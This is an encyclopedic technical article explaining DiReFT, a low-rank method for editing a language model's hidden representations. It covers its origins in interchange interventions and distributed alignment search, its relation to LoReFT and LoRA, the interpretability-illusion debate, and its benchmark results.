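# DiReFT: direct low-rank editing of a language model's hidden representations

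## From interchange interventions to trained edits

DiReFT is a method for adapting a large language model to a task without changing the model's weights. It trains a small function that edits the vectors passing through the model, at chosen layers and for chosen tokens. Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced it in *ReFT* (2024) as a simplified form of LoReFT, another of their methods. Both belong to a family they named representation finetuning, or ReFT. LoReFT comes from interpretability research, where experimenters overwrite part of a network's internal state to find out what that part does. Most of LoReFT's formula was already in use for these experiments.

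### Hidden representations, PEFT and LoRA

A Transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of d numbers. In LLaMA-1 7B, a 2023 model used in much of the work on ReFT, d is 4,096. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to every token's vector, and the result is the token's hidden representation at that layer, written h. This running sum is called the residual stream. The model computes the probabilities of the next token from the last token's vector at the final layer. To update a token's vector, a layer also uses the vectors of earlier tokens, so changing one vector in the prompt can alter everything the model writes afterwards.

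Ordinary finetuning updates all of a model's weights, which takes a lot of compute and memory when the model is large. Parameter-efficient finetuning (PEFT) trains a small number of parameters and leaves the rest frozen. The most popular PEFT method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). *LoRA* (2021) reports that it trains 10,000 times fewer parameters than full finetuning on GPT-3. LoRA changes the output of a frozen weight matrix M for an input x from Mx to Mx + αBAx, in the notation of *PreFT* (Lanpouthakoun, Arora et al., 2026). A has only r rows and B only r columns, where the rank r is far smaller than the dimensions of M, and α is a fixed scale. After training, one can add αBA to M, and the adapted model then runs as fast as the original.

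The residual stream has no weight matrix for LoRA to attach to, since it is only a sum. ReFT methods edit that sum directly.

### Swapping one internal value

An interchange intervention is an experiment that runs a network on two inputs and copies one internal value from the second run into the first. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose the hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, stores their sum at some internal location, and then adds the third. On the input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. The experimenter runs it on (4, 5, 6) and records the vector at the suspected location, then runs it on (1, 2, 3) again and overwrites that location with the recorded vector partway through the computation. If the location does hold the partial sum, the swap replaces 3 with 9, and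 the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. If it still outputs 6, the swap had no effect on the result.

One successful swap proves little. With these numbers, a network that stored the sum of the *last* two numbers at that location would also answer 12, because 1 + 11 is 12. The full claim requires the prediction to hold for every pair of inputs. Real networks rarely meet that standard, so researchers report the share of swaps that come out as predicted, called interchange intervention accuracy. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) compared rival hypotheses of this kind in a GPT-2 small trained on this task. For each layer, it considered the hypotheses that the model had so far summed none of the numbers, one of the three possible pairs, or all three.

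The swap is appealing because it tests whether the network uses the information in a hidden representation. An older technique, probing, trains a classifier to extract information from the representation, but the classifier can succeed even if the network never uses that information afterwards. Geiger and colleagues constructed a small network in which this happens. Much of the literature calls the swap "activation patching", and *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) proposes treating that term and "interchange intervention" as synonyms.

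### Swapping a subspace

The 2021 procedure assumes that each quantity sits in its own group of neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a tiny network that shows how this assumption can fail. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. Its first layer rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees and puts the result in two hidden neurons. The output is the sum of these neurons minus 1.8, and a positive output means "true". The network is correct on all four possible input pairs.

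The network stores its two inputs separately before combining them, but along directions that are tilted relative to its neurons. Swapping a single neuron's value can therefore make it look as though the inputs are not stored separately. On (0, 1) the two neurons hold −0.34 and 0.94; on (1, 1) they hold 0.60 and 1.28. If the first neuron stored the first input, moving its value from the second run into the first would change the answer to "true", as though both inputs were 1. Instead, the output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means "false". A swap along the tilted direction gives the right answer.

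A distributed interchange intervention (DII) is a swap of that kind. In the notation that ReFT inherits, it reads:

DII(b, s, R) = b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb)

Here b is the hidden representation from the base input, the run whose output the experimenter wants to see, and s is the representation at the same place from the source input. R is a matrix with r rows and d columns. Its rows are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and all are at right angles to each other. Rb and Rs are the coordinates of b and s along these r directions, and the difference Rs − Rb is the change that the swap has to make. Rᵀ, the transpose of R, turns this difference into a vector of d numbers, which the formula adds to b. The result has the source's coordinates in the r chosen directions and the base's coordinates in the other d − r.

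In the small network, d is 2 and R needs only one direction, (0.94, 0.34). Rb = 0 and Rs = 1, which are the first inputs of the two runs. Rᵀ turns the difference, Rs − Rb = 1, into the vector (0.94, 0.34), and adding that to b gives (0.60, 1.28). The output is now 0.08, and the network's answer is "true".

Nobody can guess the right directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so distributed alignment search (DAS), which the same 2023 paper introduced, learns them by gradient descent. A training example consists of a base input, one or more source inputs, the variable to swap, and a counterfactual label. The label is the answer that the algorithm in the causal hypothesis gives after the same swap (12, in the addition example). DAS runs the network with the DII in place, measures how far its output is from the label, and adjusts only R to reduce the difference, keeping the network frozen.

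*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) had earlier used that objective to train the network itself, so that it would acquire the hypothesised structure. DAS leaves the network unchanged and learns only the subspace, but the experimenter still has to choose r. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), the other DAS paper on which LoReFT builds, replaced that manual choice with a learned mask over the rotated dimensions. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS in a more general form, in which any invertible function can replace the rotation.

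DAS can work much better than swapping neurons. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation, both equal or both unequal. The natural algorithm checks whether each pair is equal, then compares the two results. In a 16-neuron layer, DAS found subspaces for these two results in which every swap had the predicted effect. With the best groups of neurons found by brute-force search, only 60% of swaps did, where chance was 50%. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) still uses much the same method, learning an orthogonal low-rank matrix from counterfactual labels to study how a Llama model reasons about cyclic concepts.

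### From a swap to a trained edit

The source representation s enters the DII formula only through Rs, which is a list of r numbers. Anyone who can supply r suitable numbers in another way has no need of a source input. LoReFT computes them from the representation that it is about to edit:

Φ(h) = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The representation h replaces the base, and b, which denoted the base in the DII formula, is now a trained bias of r numbers. W is a trained matrix of the same shape as R. Wh + b replaces Rs, and Wu and colleagues call it a "learned projected source". Multiplying the edited representation Φ(h) by R gives RΦ(h) = Wh + b, because the rows of R are orthonormal, so RRᵀ is the identity and the two Rh terms cancel. The edit therefore sets the r coordinates to their new values and leaves h unchanged in every direction orthogonal to the rows of R. The difference term, −Rh, removes the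 old coordinates. DiReFT, h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b), drops both this term and the requirement that the rows be orthonormal.

R, W and b together contain 2rd + r numbers. At rank 8 in LLaMA-1 7B, one edit has 65,544 parameters, compared with about seven billion in the whole model.

LoReFT differs from DAS more in its training data than in its formula. DAS learns from triples of base input, source input and counterfactual label, and the label depends on a hypothesis about how the network works. LoReFT learns from ordinary task data, which pairs a prompt with the desired answer, and uses no source input or causal model. The two procedures can look nearly identical in code, with a frozen network, a low-rank edit and a cross-entropy loss, but their scores mean different things. A high score in DAS supports a claim about what the network computes, and a low one counts against it. A high score in LoReFT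 shows that some edit in r directions is enough to make the model produce the desired answers, but it does not show whether the model already used those directions for a similar purpose.

In the first version of *ReFT* (2024), Wu and colleagues point out that DAS can find effective subspaces even in a Transformer with random weights. This had already started a dispute over what people can conclude from such subspaces, but the same flexibility is an advantage for someone who wants to steer a model.

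A memorisation test in that version shows the difference. Wu and colleagues took a rank-1 LoReFT and removed the Wh term, so that the edit set a single coordinate to the same value for every prompt. They applied it at one layer, to the last token of a short prompt, and trained its 4,097 parameters to make LLaMA-1 7B recite the opening of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. At most layers the model reproduced up to 2,048 tokens without an error. It reproduced only 128 when the tokens were random, which suggests that the model had largely memorised the book during pretraining and that the edit triggered its recall. The loss rewarded only reproducing the text, so it would be odd to conclude that the trained direction was the model's own variable for the text of *Alice*.

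Wu and colleagues did not know why such small edits work so well. They suggest that an edit may create new causal pathways in the later layers or change the strength of existing ones, and they leave tracing those effects to future work.

### Function, positions, layer

ReFT generalises LoReFT to any edit specified by a function Φ that maps one vector of d numbers to another, a set P of token positions, and a layer l. Wu and colleagues call this triple an intervention. After layer l produces its representations, the intervention replaces each representation h at the positions in P with Φ(h) and leaves the other positions unchanged. The later layers then compute from the edited values. A ReFT method is a set of such interventions, no two of which edit the same position at the same layer.

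The definition also covers earlier work. Activation addition, a steering technique, records the difference between a model's representations on two contrasting prompts and adds a multiple of that difference to the representations in later runs. In the triple, the function is h + c·a, where a is the recorded difference and c is a scale chosen by hand. The function is applied at all positions in a single layer. Unlike LoReFT and DiReFT, activation addition doesn't learn its function by gradient descent.

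For their own methods Wu and colleagues edited the first p and the last s tokens of the prompt and nothing in between. They tuned p and s for each kind of task, along with the set of layers. With p and s fixed, the number of edited positions does not grow with the length of the prompt, and neither does the added cost. The tokens that the model generates get no edit at all; they feel the effect only because they draw on the edited prompt tokens. When a prompt has fewer than p + s tokens the two stretches would overlap, so the method cuts p to at most half the prompt's length, rounded down, and s to at most half, rounded up. With p = s = 5 and a prompt of seven tokens, it edits the first three and the last four. (Lanpouthakoun and colleagues later gave up this scheme and edited either the whole prompt or every token.)

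The edited positions in a layer can either share one function (the tied variant) or each have their own (the untied variant). With p = s = 2 over four layers, the untied variant trains 16 functions and the tied variant trains four. The advice in the first version's appendix is to tie as much as possible, since this saves parameters and sometimes improves results.

Training for text generation uses the usual language-modelling loss. For a prompt x and a target answer y₁, …, yₖ, it minimises

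−Σᵢ log p_Φ(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

where p_Φ is the frozen model with the interventions in place. This is the cross-entropy: it is small when the edited model gives a high probability to each correct token. At each step the model sees the correct earlier tokens, whatever it would have written itself, a practice known as teacher forcing. The gradient passes back through the frozen layers and changes only the parameters of Φ. For classification, Wu and colleagues put a small trained classifier on top of the first token's final representation and trained it together with the interventions, using the cross-entropy of the correct class.

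### When DiReFT entered the paper

LoReFT is the only new method in the first version of *ReFT*, from April 2024. The May 2024 revision added DiReFT, which its abstract describes as an ablation of LoReFT "that trades some performance for increased efficiency". An ablation is a copy of a method with some part removed, usually to learn what that part contributes. The version published at the NeurIPS conference later that year still calls DiReFT an ablation, but it also presents DiReFT beside LoReFT as one of two "instantiations" of ReFT and gives it separate rows in the results.

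## The DiReFT formula and what it removes

Without LoReFT's orthonormal rows and difference term, the formula for DiReFT is

Φ(h) = h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b)

W₁ and W₂ are trained matrices, each with r rows and d columns, and b is a trained bias of r numbers. Multiplying h by W₁ gives r numbers, each a weighted sum of the entries of h. Adding b shifts each of these numbers by an amount that is the same for every token. Multiplying by W₂ᵀ turns the r numbers into a vector of d numbers, which the formula adds to h.

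In a small example, d = 3, r = 1, h = (1, 1, 1), W₁ = (1, 0, 0), W₂ = (3, 4, 0) and b = 1. W₁h is the first entry of h, which is 1, and adding b gives 2. Multiplying W₂ᵀ by 2 gives (6, 8, 0), and adding this to h gives the edited representation, (7, 9, 1).

The third entry stays at 1 because W₂ has a zero there. The vector DiReFT adds to h is a linear combination of the rows of W₂, so it always lies in a subspace of at most r dimensions, as Lanpouthakoun and colleagues point out. The subspace can be smaller, because DiReFT allows two rows of W₂ to point the same way.

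### LoRA without a weight matrix

LoRA's formula is Mx + αBAx. If M is the identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, and x = h, α = 1, B = W₂ᵀ and A = W₁, the formula becomes h + W₂ᵀW₁h, which is DiReFT without the bias. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues define the two methods this way, treating the residual stream at a given layer as an identity map. *ReFT* describes DiReFT as LoRA applied "directly to hidden representations", and the "Di" in the name comes from "directly".

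| | LoRA | DiReFT | LoReFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | Mx + αBAx | h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b) | h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh) |
| Place of the edit | output of a weight matrix | residual stream | residual stream |
| Constraint | none | none | R has orthonormal rows |
| Tokens affected | normally all | chosen positions | chosen positions |
| Merges into the weights | yes | no | no |

LoRA is most similar to DiReFT when applied only to the matrix that produces an attention layer's output, because that output is added directly to the residual stream. *ReFT* notes this similarity but says that earlier work found LoRA on attention layers alone to be suboptimal. LoRA applied this way still computes its correction from the vector that enters the matrix, whereas DiReFT uses h, the sum of everything the layers have added so far.

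LoRA's update can be merged into M after training, but DiReFT has no weight matrix to absorb its correction. Inserting I + W₂ᵀW₁ into the residual stream as a new matrix would take 16.8 million multiplications per token in LLaMA-1 7B, compared with 65,536 for the low-rank form at rank 8. Folding the edit into the next layer's matrices would not work, because the residual stream would still carry the unedited h to all later layers. Merged weights also act on every token, while DiReFT edits only some of them. The software therefore has to run the edit as a separate step.

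This disadvantage shrinks when one server runs many adapted models at once. Requests in the same batch then need different corrections to the same matrix, so serving systems such as Punica and S-LoRA also keep LoRA unmerged.

### Adding instead of overwriting

Because R has orthonormal rows, LoReFT sets the r coordinates of h exactly to Wh + b. The corresponding calculation for DiReFT is

W₂Φ(h) = W₂h + W₂W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b)

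The edit keeps the old value, W₂h, and adds the number DiReFT computes, multiplied by W₂W₂ᵀ. In the example, W₂h is 7, W₂W₂ᵀ is 25 and DiReFT computes 2, so the new value is 7 + 25 × 2 = 57. The 2 is the multiple of W₂ that DiReFT adds to h.

Restoring the difference term would make the edit an overwrite only if the rows of W₂ were also orthonormal. The formula would be h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b − W₂h). In the example, the target for the W₂ coordinate would be 2 and the old value is 7, so the difference is −5. W₂ᵀ turns that into (−15, −20, 0), and the result is (−14, −19, 1), whose W₂ coordinate is −118. The coordinate falls by 125 instead of 5 because the squared length of W₂ is 25.

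### The same functions in two forms

All the same, DiReFT and LoReFT can express exactly the same functions at any given rank. To turn a DiReFT edit into a LoReFT edit, factor W₂ᵀ as RᵀC, where R has r orthonormal rows and C is a matrix with r rows and r columns. The standard QR decomposition does this for any W₂. Then

W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b) = Rᵀ(CW₁h + Cb) = Rᵀ((CW₁ + R)h + Cb − Rh)

The last step adds and subtracts Rh inside the bracket, which gives LoReFT's edit with W = CW₁ + R and bias b′ = Cb. Conversely, any LoReFT edit is a DiReFT edit with W₂ = R, W₁ = W − R and the same bias.

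In the example, W₂ = (3, 4, 0) has length 5, so R = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and C = 5. This gives W = (5, 0, 0) + (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (5.6, 0.8, 0) and b′ = 5. The old coordinate Rh is 1.4, and the new one, Wh + b′, is 6.4 + 5 = 11.4. They differ by 10, so the edit adds 10R = (6, 8, 0) to h, which gives (7, 9, 1) again. The coordinate of this vector along R is 4.2 + 7.2 = 11.4, as LoReFT requires.

DiReFT can erase information even though it has no difference term. *ReFT* describes a steering operation from earlier work as a special case of LoReFT. The operation subtracts c times the component of h along some vector a, so c = 1 removes that component entirely. DiReFT can do the same with W₂ = a, W₁ = −c·a/‖a‖² and b = 0, where ‖a‖ is the length of a, but it has to learn the subtraction, which is built into LoReFT. Adding a difference term to DiReFT's formula while leaving W₂ unconstrained doesn't change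 the set of functions it can represent, because W₁ can absorb the extra −W₂h.

So the constraint can affect only which of these functions training finds, and how quickly. In DiReFT, doubling W₂ and halving W₁ and b leaves the edit unchanged but changes the next training step. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the edited representation. Plain gradient descent with step size η changes b by −ηW₂g, which changes the edited representation by −ηW₂ᵀW₂g. With W₂ = (3, 4, 0), that change is 25 times as large as with a row of length one, and after the doubling it is 100 times as large. In LoReFT the row always has length one. The AdamW optimiser, which Wu, Arora and colleagues used, rescales gradients, so the size of the change grows roughly with the length of W₂ instead of its square. They also cite earlier evidence that orthogonality constraints improve LoRA.

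### What an effective edit shows about the model

The equivalence means that a trained DiReFT can also be written as an overwrite, so overwriting a value is a weaker reason to consider LoReFT closer to a causal experiment. LoReFT's overwriting also differs from an interchange intervention, where the new value comes from another input and does not depend on the old one. In LoReFT, the new value is Wh + b, and Wh can depend on the coordinates that the edit replaces. In the example, moving h by one unit along R raises the new coordinate by 4. The old coordinates would have no influence only if WRᵀ were zero, which LoReFT's training does not require.

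Even a real swap may not show which information a model normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a swap can change the model's behaviour in the predicted way without changing that information. Their smallest example is a network that takes a number x, holds the hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The output is therefore x, and it comes from the third value. The first value has no effect on the output, and the second would have one if it were not always 0.

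Swapping along the direction halfway between the first two values, (0.71, 0.71, 0), from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the hidden values to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which matches the run with x = 5, although the third value, which normally carries the signal, is still 1. The swap takes the difference between the two inputs from the first value, which the output ignores, and writes it to the second, which is normally 0.

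Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model reads a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, and it should name Mary. They used DAS to search for a direction encoding which name came first. They mainly measured how much a swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, as a difference in log-odds. A reduction of more than 100% means the model on average preferred the wrong name.

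Makelov and colleagues tested DAS on one of the model's MLP (feed-forward) layers, which an earlier analysis had found to matter little for this task. Swapping along the DAS direction reduced the preference by 46.7%. Swapping along only the part of that direction that the layer can pass on reduced it by 13.5%, and swapping the layer's entire activation slightly increased it. In the residual stream just after this layer, swapping along the DAS direction reduced the preference by 140.7%, and using only the part most relevant to the later attention heads that copy the name still reduced it by 127.5%. Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS in the residual stream because everything the model has computed for a token up to that layer passes through it, so no earlier component can bypass the swap.

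DiReFT also edits the residual stream, but the reassurance doesn't apply to it, because DiReFT can write any value, while a swap can insert only values that some input produces. In the three-value network, setting W₁ = 0, W₂ = (0, 1, 0) and b = 2 makes DiReFT turn (1, 0, 1) into (1, 2, 1), which changes the output from 1 to 5. A swap along that direction would do nothing, because the second value is 0 for every input.

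Makelov and colleagues met a similar case in ROME, a method that changes a fact the model recalls by adding a rank-1 matrix to an MLP layer's output weights. An ordinary swap could not match such an edit, partly because its direction must have length one. They dropped that requirement and subtracted (v·x)v from the layer's activation x, with v of any length. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, this came close to ROME's edits. Their substitute has the form of a rank-1 DiReFT with W₂ = v, W₁ = −v and no bias. (Inside an MLP layer, unlike in the residual stream, it does merge into the weights, because a single matrix receives the activation.)

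An editing method is allowed to alter the model, so they do not fault an edit for working through a normally inactive pathway. They think it is a mistake, however, to conclude from a successful edit that the layer had stored the fact. The same reasoning applies to a DiReFT that performs well on a task.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), four of whom later co-wrote *ReFT*, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that even the third value in the small network, which everyone agrees carries the signal, would fail the test. The part of its direction (0, 0, 1) that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculated that swapping along that part alone gives 1.8, while the full swap gives 5.

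This counterexample depends on the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) being too short, with a length of 0.45. A swap replaces a coordinate exactly only if the direction has length one, as in LoReFT. At length one, the swap gives 5, but it also gives 5 for the direction that Makelov and colleagues call illusory, so the test cannot distinguish the two directions here. The results match because the network has a single output, which makes the effective part of any direction a multiple of (0, 2, 1). Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this network, because rotating the axes of the hidden layer exchanges the two directions' roles.

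The reply is stronger on the experiments. The MLP swap that reduced GPT-2's preference by 46.7% changed its answer in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues interpreted this as a failure to find any relevant structure. A model can lose half of its preference by going from 50.5% to 50.25% confidence, without changing its answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to a behaviour, so a partial effect from one of them is still meaningful. In their factual recall experiments, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues objected that such a direction only has to make the model return the other fact's answer, and would probably not generalise.

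The two groups agree about the residual stream, where DAS directions changed the answer in 74.8% of cases for Makelov and colleagues and in about 70% for Wu and colleagues. They disagree over whether weak effects elsewhere reflect real structure in the model or are produced by the search.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, raised a more general problem. They proved that if any invertible function can replace the rotation in DAS, then any algorithm can be made to fit any network that solves the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that no layer gives two inputs the same representation and that every layer has some representation leading to each possible output. In their experiments, non-linear functions reached a perfect score on the Mary-and-John task even in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With linear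 maps, the scores followed the model's ability more closely.

The theorem does not guarantee that anyone can learn such a function from limited data. When the test sentences used names absent from training, the learned function scored poorly. Sutter and colleagues conclude that a causal analysis needs an assumption about how models encode information, and that linearity is one such assumption. Linearity has some support. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do use non-linear codes.

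DiReFT's edit is linear apart from the bias, so it lacks the unlimited flexibility that the theorem relies on. To test whether the model normally uses the directions that a trained DiReFT edits, a researcher could take R from the factorisation, swap the coordinates between pairs of inputs, and check the predictions on inputs not used in training.

### Combining edits

Orthonormal rows are also useful for training different directions on different tasks, which *ReFT* illustrates with a rank-8 LoReFT on LLaMA-1 7B. Wu, Arora and colleagues divided the eight directions into two groups of four. They trained one group on 1,000 examples that begin in English and continue in German, and the other on 1,000 instruction-following examples. Each example updated only its own group. Training took less than ten minutes on one GPU.

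They then asked the model how to reduce air pollution. With only the German group active, it wrote a short German fragment about cleaning the air. With only the instruction group active, it gave a numbered list of suggestions in English. With both active, it answered with a list in German, a combination neither set of training examples had taught. A question about stopping a Linux process gave a similar result. These are two sample answers without scores, and they did not compare the results with those from overlapping directions, so it is unclear how much the orthogonality contributed.

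Orthogonality does guarantee that the groups do not overwrite each other. All eight rows are orthonormal, so one group's edit has no component in the other group's directions. When both groups are applied to the same h, each sets its own four coordinates to the values it would have set alone. The later layers receive both edits and can still mix their effects.

Separately trained DiReFT edits have no such guarantee, because nothing keeps the rows of one W₂ at right angles to those of another. If a second edit adds (0, 5, 0) to the earlier example, the coordinate along (0.6, 0.8, 0) becomes 15.4 instead of the 11.4 that the first edit alone would produce. Rewriting both edits in LoReFT form makes the rows orthonormal within each edit but does not remove the overlap between the two. Two LoReFT edits trained separately can overlap in the same way. The separation in the experiment came from dividing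 a single orthonormal matrix before training.

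## Accuracy and cost against LoReFT and LoRA

DiReFT and LoReFT can represent the same edits, so any gap between their scores must come from training. Wu, Arora and colleagues compared the two methods on nine pairings of model and benchmark in 2024, and LoReFT's average was higher on all nine, by 0.75 to 2 points. DiReFT scored higher than LoRA on commonsense questions and instruction-following, but lower on arithmetic and on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks.

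| Benchmark and model | DiReFT | LoReFT | LoRA | Parameters trained, DiReFT and LoReFT | Parameters trained, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense, LLaMA-1 7B | 79.0 | 80.2 | 74.7 | 0.031% | 0.826% |
| Commonsense, LLaMA-1 13B | 82.2 | 83.3 | 80.5 | 0.025% | 0.670% |
| Commonsense, Llama-2 7B | 80.9 | 81.8 | 77.6 | 0.031% | 0.826% |
| Commonsense, Llama-3 8B | 85.4 | 86.6 | 80.8 | 0.026% | 0.700% |
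| Arithmetic, LLaMA-1 7B | 40.6 | 42.6 | 46.9 | 0.031% | 0.826% |
| Arithmetic, LLaMA-1 13B | 48.0 | 49.6 | 51.1 | 0.025% | 0.670% |
| Instructions, Llama-2 7B | 84.85 | 85.60 | 81.48 | 0.0039% | 0.1245% |
| GLUE, RoBERTa-base | 83.2 | 84.2 | 84.7 | 0.015% | 0.239% |
| GLUE, RoBERTa-large | 87.4 | 88.2 | 88.1 | 0.014% | 0.225% |

### Commonsense and arithmetic

The commonsense benchmark combines eight sets of questions on subjects such as everyday physics, social situations and school science. The models trained on about 170,000 examples from all eight sets and had to write only the chosen answer, without reasoning. Over three runs, LoReFT had a higher average score than DiReFT in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and question set. The gap was widest on WinoGrande, where the model picks one of two words to fill a blank. On that set, with LLaMA-1 7B, DiReFT scored 80.5 and LoReFT scored 84.2.

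On that model DiReFT beat LoRA by 4.3 points while training about 27 times fewer parameters. It also beat DoRA, a variant of LoRA that trains the size and direction of the weights separately, by 79.0 to 78.1. The lead over DoRA comes from HellaSwag, a question set in which the model picks the most likely ending to a passage. DiReFT scored 92.5 on it and DoRA 84.8, while both average 77.1 over the other seven sets. On Llama-3 8B, DiReFT and DoRA were almost level, at 85.4 and 85.2.

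Wu, Arora and colleagues took the LoRA and DoRA scores from earlier papers instead of training those models themselves. The commonsense scores come from the paper that introduced DoRA, the arithmetic scores from an earlier comparison of PEFT methods, and most of the rest from the paper on RED, a method that rescales and shifts hidden representations. They tuned their own methods on data separate from the test sets, and they point out that much of the PEFT literature tunes directly on test data, which would inflate the older scores.

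A baseline copied from another paper can also be too low. For RTE, one of the GLUE tasks, *ReFT* cites two LoRA scores on RoBERTa-base, 75.3 from the RED paper and 86.6 from the paper on VeRA, a LoRA variant. DiReFT's mean score was 76.4 and its median was 77.0, so it is either slightly ahead of LoRA or about ten points behind, depending on the source.

LoReFT was also trained for longer than DoRA, with six passes over the commonsense data instead of three. When Wu, Arora and colleagues repeated the LoReFT runs with three passes and a matching number of updates, the score on LLaMA-1 7B fell only from 80.2 to 79.5. They report this check only for LoReFT.

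For the arithmetic benchmark, Wu, Arora and colleagues trained the models on word problems with worked solutions written by a language model, then tested them on four problem sets. They left out three other sets because test questions from those sets had leaked into the training data. The models had to write out their reasoning, but only the final answer counted.

On arithmetic benchmarks, DiReFT trailed LoRA by an average of 6.3 points on the 7B model and 3.1 on the 13B model. The gap was largest on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school math problems, where DiReFT scored 24.1 against LoRA's 37.5 on the 7B model and 35.8 against 47.5 on the 13B model. Even prefix-tuning, an older method that trains extra vectors placed before the prompt, scored slightly higher on the 7B model, at 24.4. DiReFT beat LoRA on AQuA, by 21.3 to 18.9 on the 7B model, but AQuA questions have five options, so random guessing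 would score about 20.

Wu, Arora and colleagues suggest that DiReFT does poorly on arithmetic because the task is harder and the answers are longer, which weakens the effect of editing only the prompt. Length can't be the whole explanation, because DiReFT did well on general instructions, where answers are also long. Errors may matter more in arithmetic, since one wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong.

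### Instruction-following and GLUE

To test instruction-following, Wu, Arora and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B on Ultrafeedback, a dataset of instructions with highly rated answers. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. DiReFT won 84.85% of these comparisons and LoReFT 85.60%, averaged over two runs. Full finetuning won 80.93%. The benchmark has 805 prompts, so the gap between DiReFT and LoReFT is about six answers. Halving LoReFT's rank lowered its win rate to 84.12%, a larger drop than switching to DiReFT caused.

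The GLUE experiments used much smaller models, RoBERTa-base (125 million parameters) and RoBERTa-large (350 million), and both methods edited them at rank 1. DiReFT scored below most other PEFT methods, and Wu, Arora and colleagues conclude that LoReFT is the better choice for small models. Results on individual tasks were noisy. On RTE with RoBERTa-base, LoReFT beat DiReFT by 2.6 points, but the standard deviation of LoReFT's score over five runs was 2.8. Wu, Arora and colleagues also replaced several random seeds for RTE and one or two for CoLA, another GLUE task, because the results were unstable. The RED paper had done the same for RTE.

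### Counting parameters

Each DiReFT function has 2rd + r parameters, as in LoReFT. At rank 8 in LLaMA-1 7B, one function in each of the 32 layers adds up to 2,097,408 parameters, or 0.031% of the model. LoReFT used this configuration for the commonsense and arithmetic tasks.

DiReFT had the same total of 2,097,408 parameters, but in a different configuration. It used rank 16, which takes 131,088 parameters per function, and edited only eight layers. Each layer had two functions, one for the first 11 tokens of the prompt and one for the last 11, which made 16 functions in all.

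*ReFT* calls this arrangement untied, although its formal definition gives every position its own function. That would have taken 22 functions per layer and about 23 million parameters, far more than the reported 0.031%. AdapterHub's *Adapter Methods*, the documentation for the Adapters software library, also describes tying as a choice between shared and separate parameters for the two ends of the prompt.

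The parameter percentages for GLUE exclude the classifier on top of the model. The edits to RoBERTa-base have 18,444 parameters, while RoBERTa's standard classifier contains a 768-by-768 matrix with 32 times as many.

### What orthonormal rows cost

DiReFT has the same number of parameters as LoReFT, so it saves no storage. Its advantage is in training, because it drops LoReFT's requirement that the rows of R be orthonormal after every update. An ordinary gradient step does not keep them orthonormal. For example, if R is the single row (1, 0) and the step adds (0, 0.5), the new row has length 1.12 instead of 1.

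PyTorch, the standard framework for training such models, solves this with an orthogonal parametrisation. Training adjusts a different, unconstrained set of numbers, and PyTorch computes R from them whenever the model needs it. For a matrix as elongated as R, the default method uses Householder reflections. A reflection is the matrix I − 2vvᵀ/‖v‖², whose columns are orthonormal for any non-zero vector v.

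When d = 2 and r = 1, PyTorch fixes the first entry of v at 1 and trains the second. If the second entry is 2, the first column of the reflection is (0.6, −0.8), which becomes R. If a gradient step then raises the entry to 3, R becomes (0.8, −0.6), which also has length one. At higher ranks, PyTorch multiplies r reflections together and keeps r columns of the product.

Building R this way takes little compute, but by default PyTorch also multiplies the result by a fixed d × d orthogonal matrix to help training converge. In LLaMA-1 7B, that matrix has 16.8 million numbers, 256 times as many as the edit. Over 32 layers, the matrices take up about two gigabytes at 32-bit precision. The multiplication takes about 134 million operations per layer, and PyTorch repeats it each time the formula uses R (twice in LoReFT) unless the programmer turns on caching.

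Over all 32 layers, this comes to about 8.6 billion multiplications per forward pass, slightly more than the frozen model needs for one token. A training batch usually contains thousands of tokens, so the arithmetic should add little to the training time of a 7B model. The memory use is more noticeable. Dropping the difference term saves even less arithmetic, reducing the edit of one token at rank 8 from 98,304 multiplications to 65,536.

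*ReFT* describes DiReFT as reducing training time but gives no measured times for it. It reports timings only for LoReFT during generation. Rank-8 edits to the last prompt token in ten layers added about 0.05 seconds when LLaMA-1 7B generated 256 tokens. DiReFT should take about the same time with the same settings, since a trained LoReFT can also run in DiReFT's form.

### Removing one part at a time

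DiReFT differs from LoReFT in two ways, so comparing them directly cannot show which change matters. Wu, Arora and colleagues therefore also trained versions with only one part removed, on the arithmetic benchmark. The table gives average accuracy over three runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

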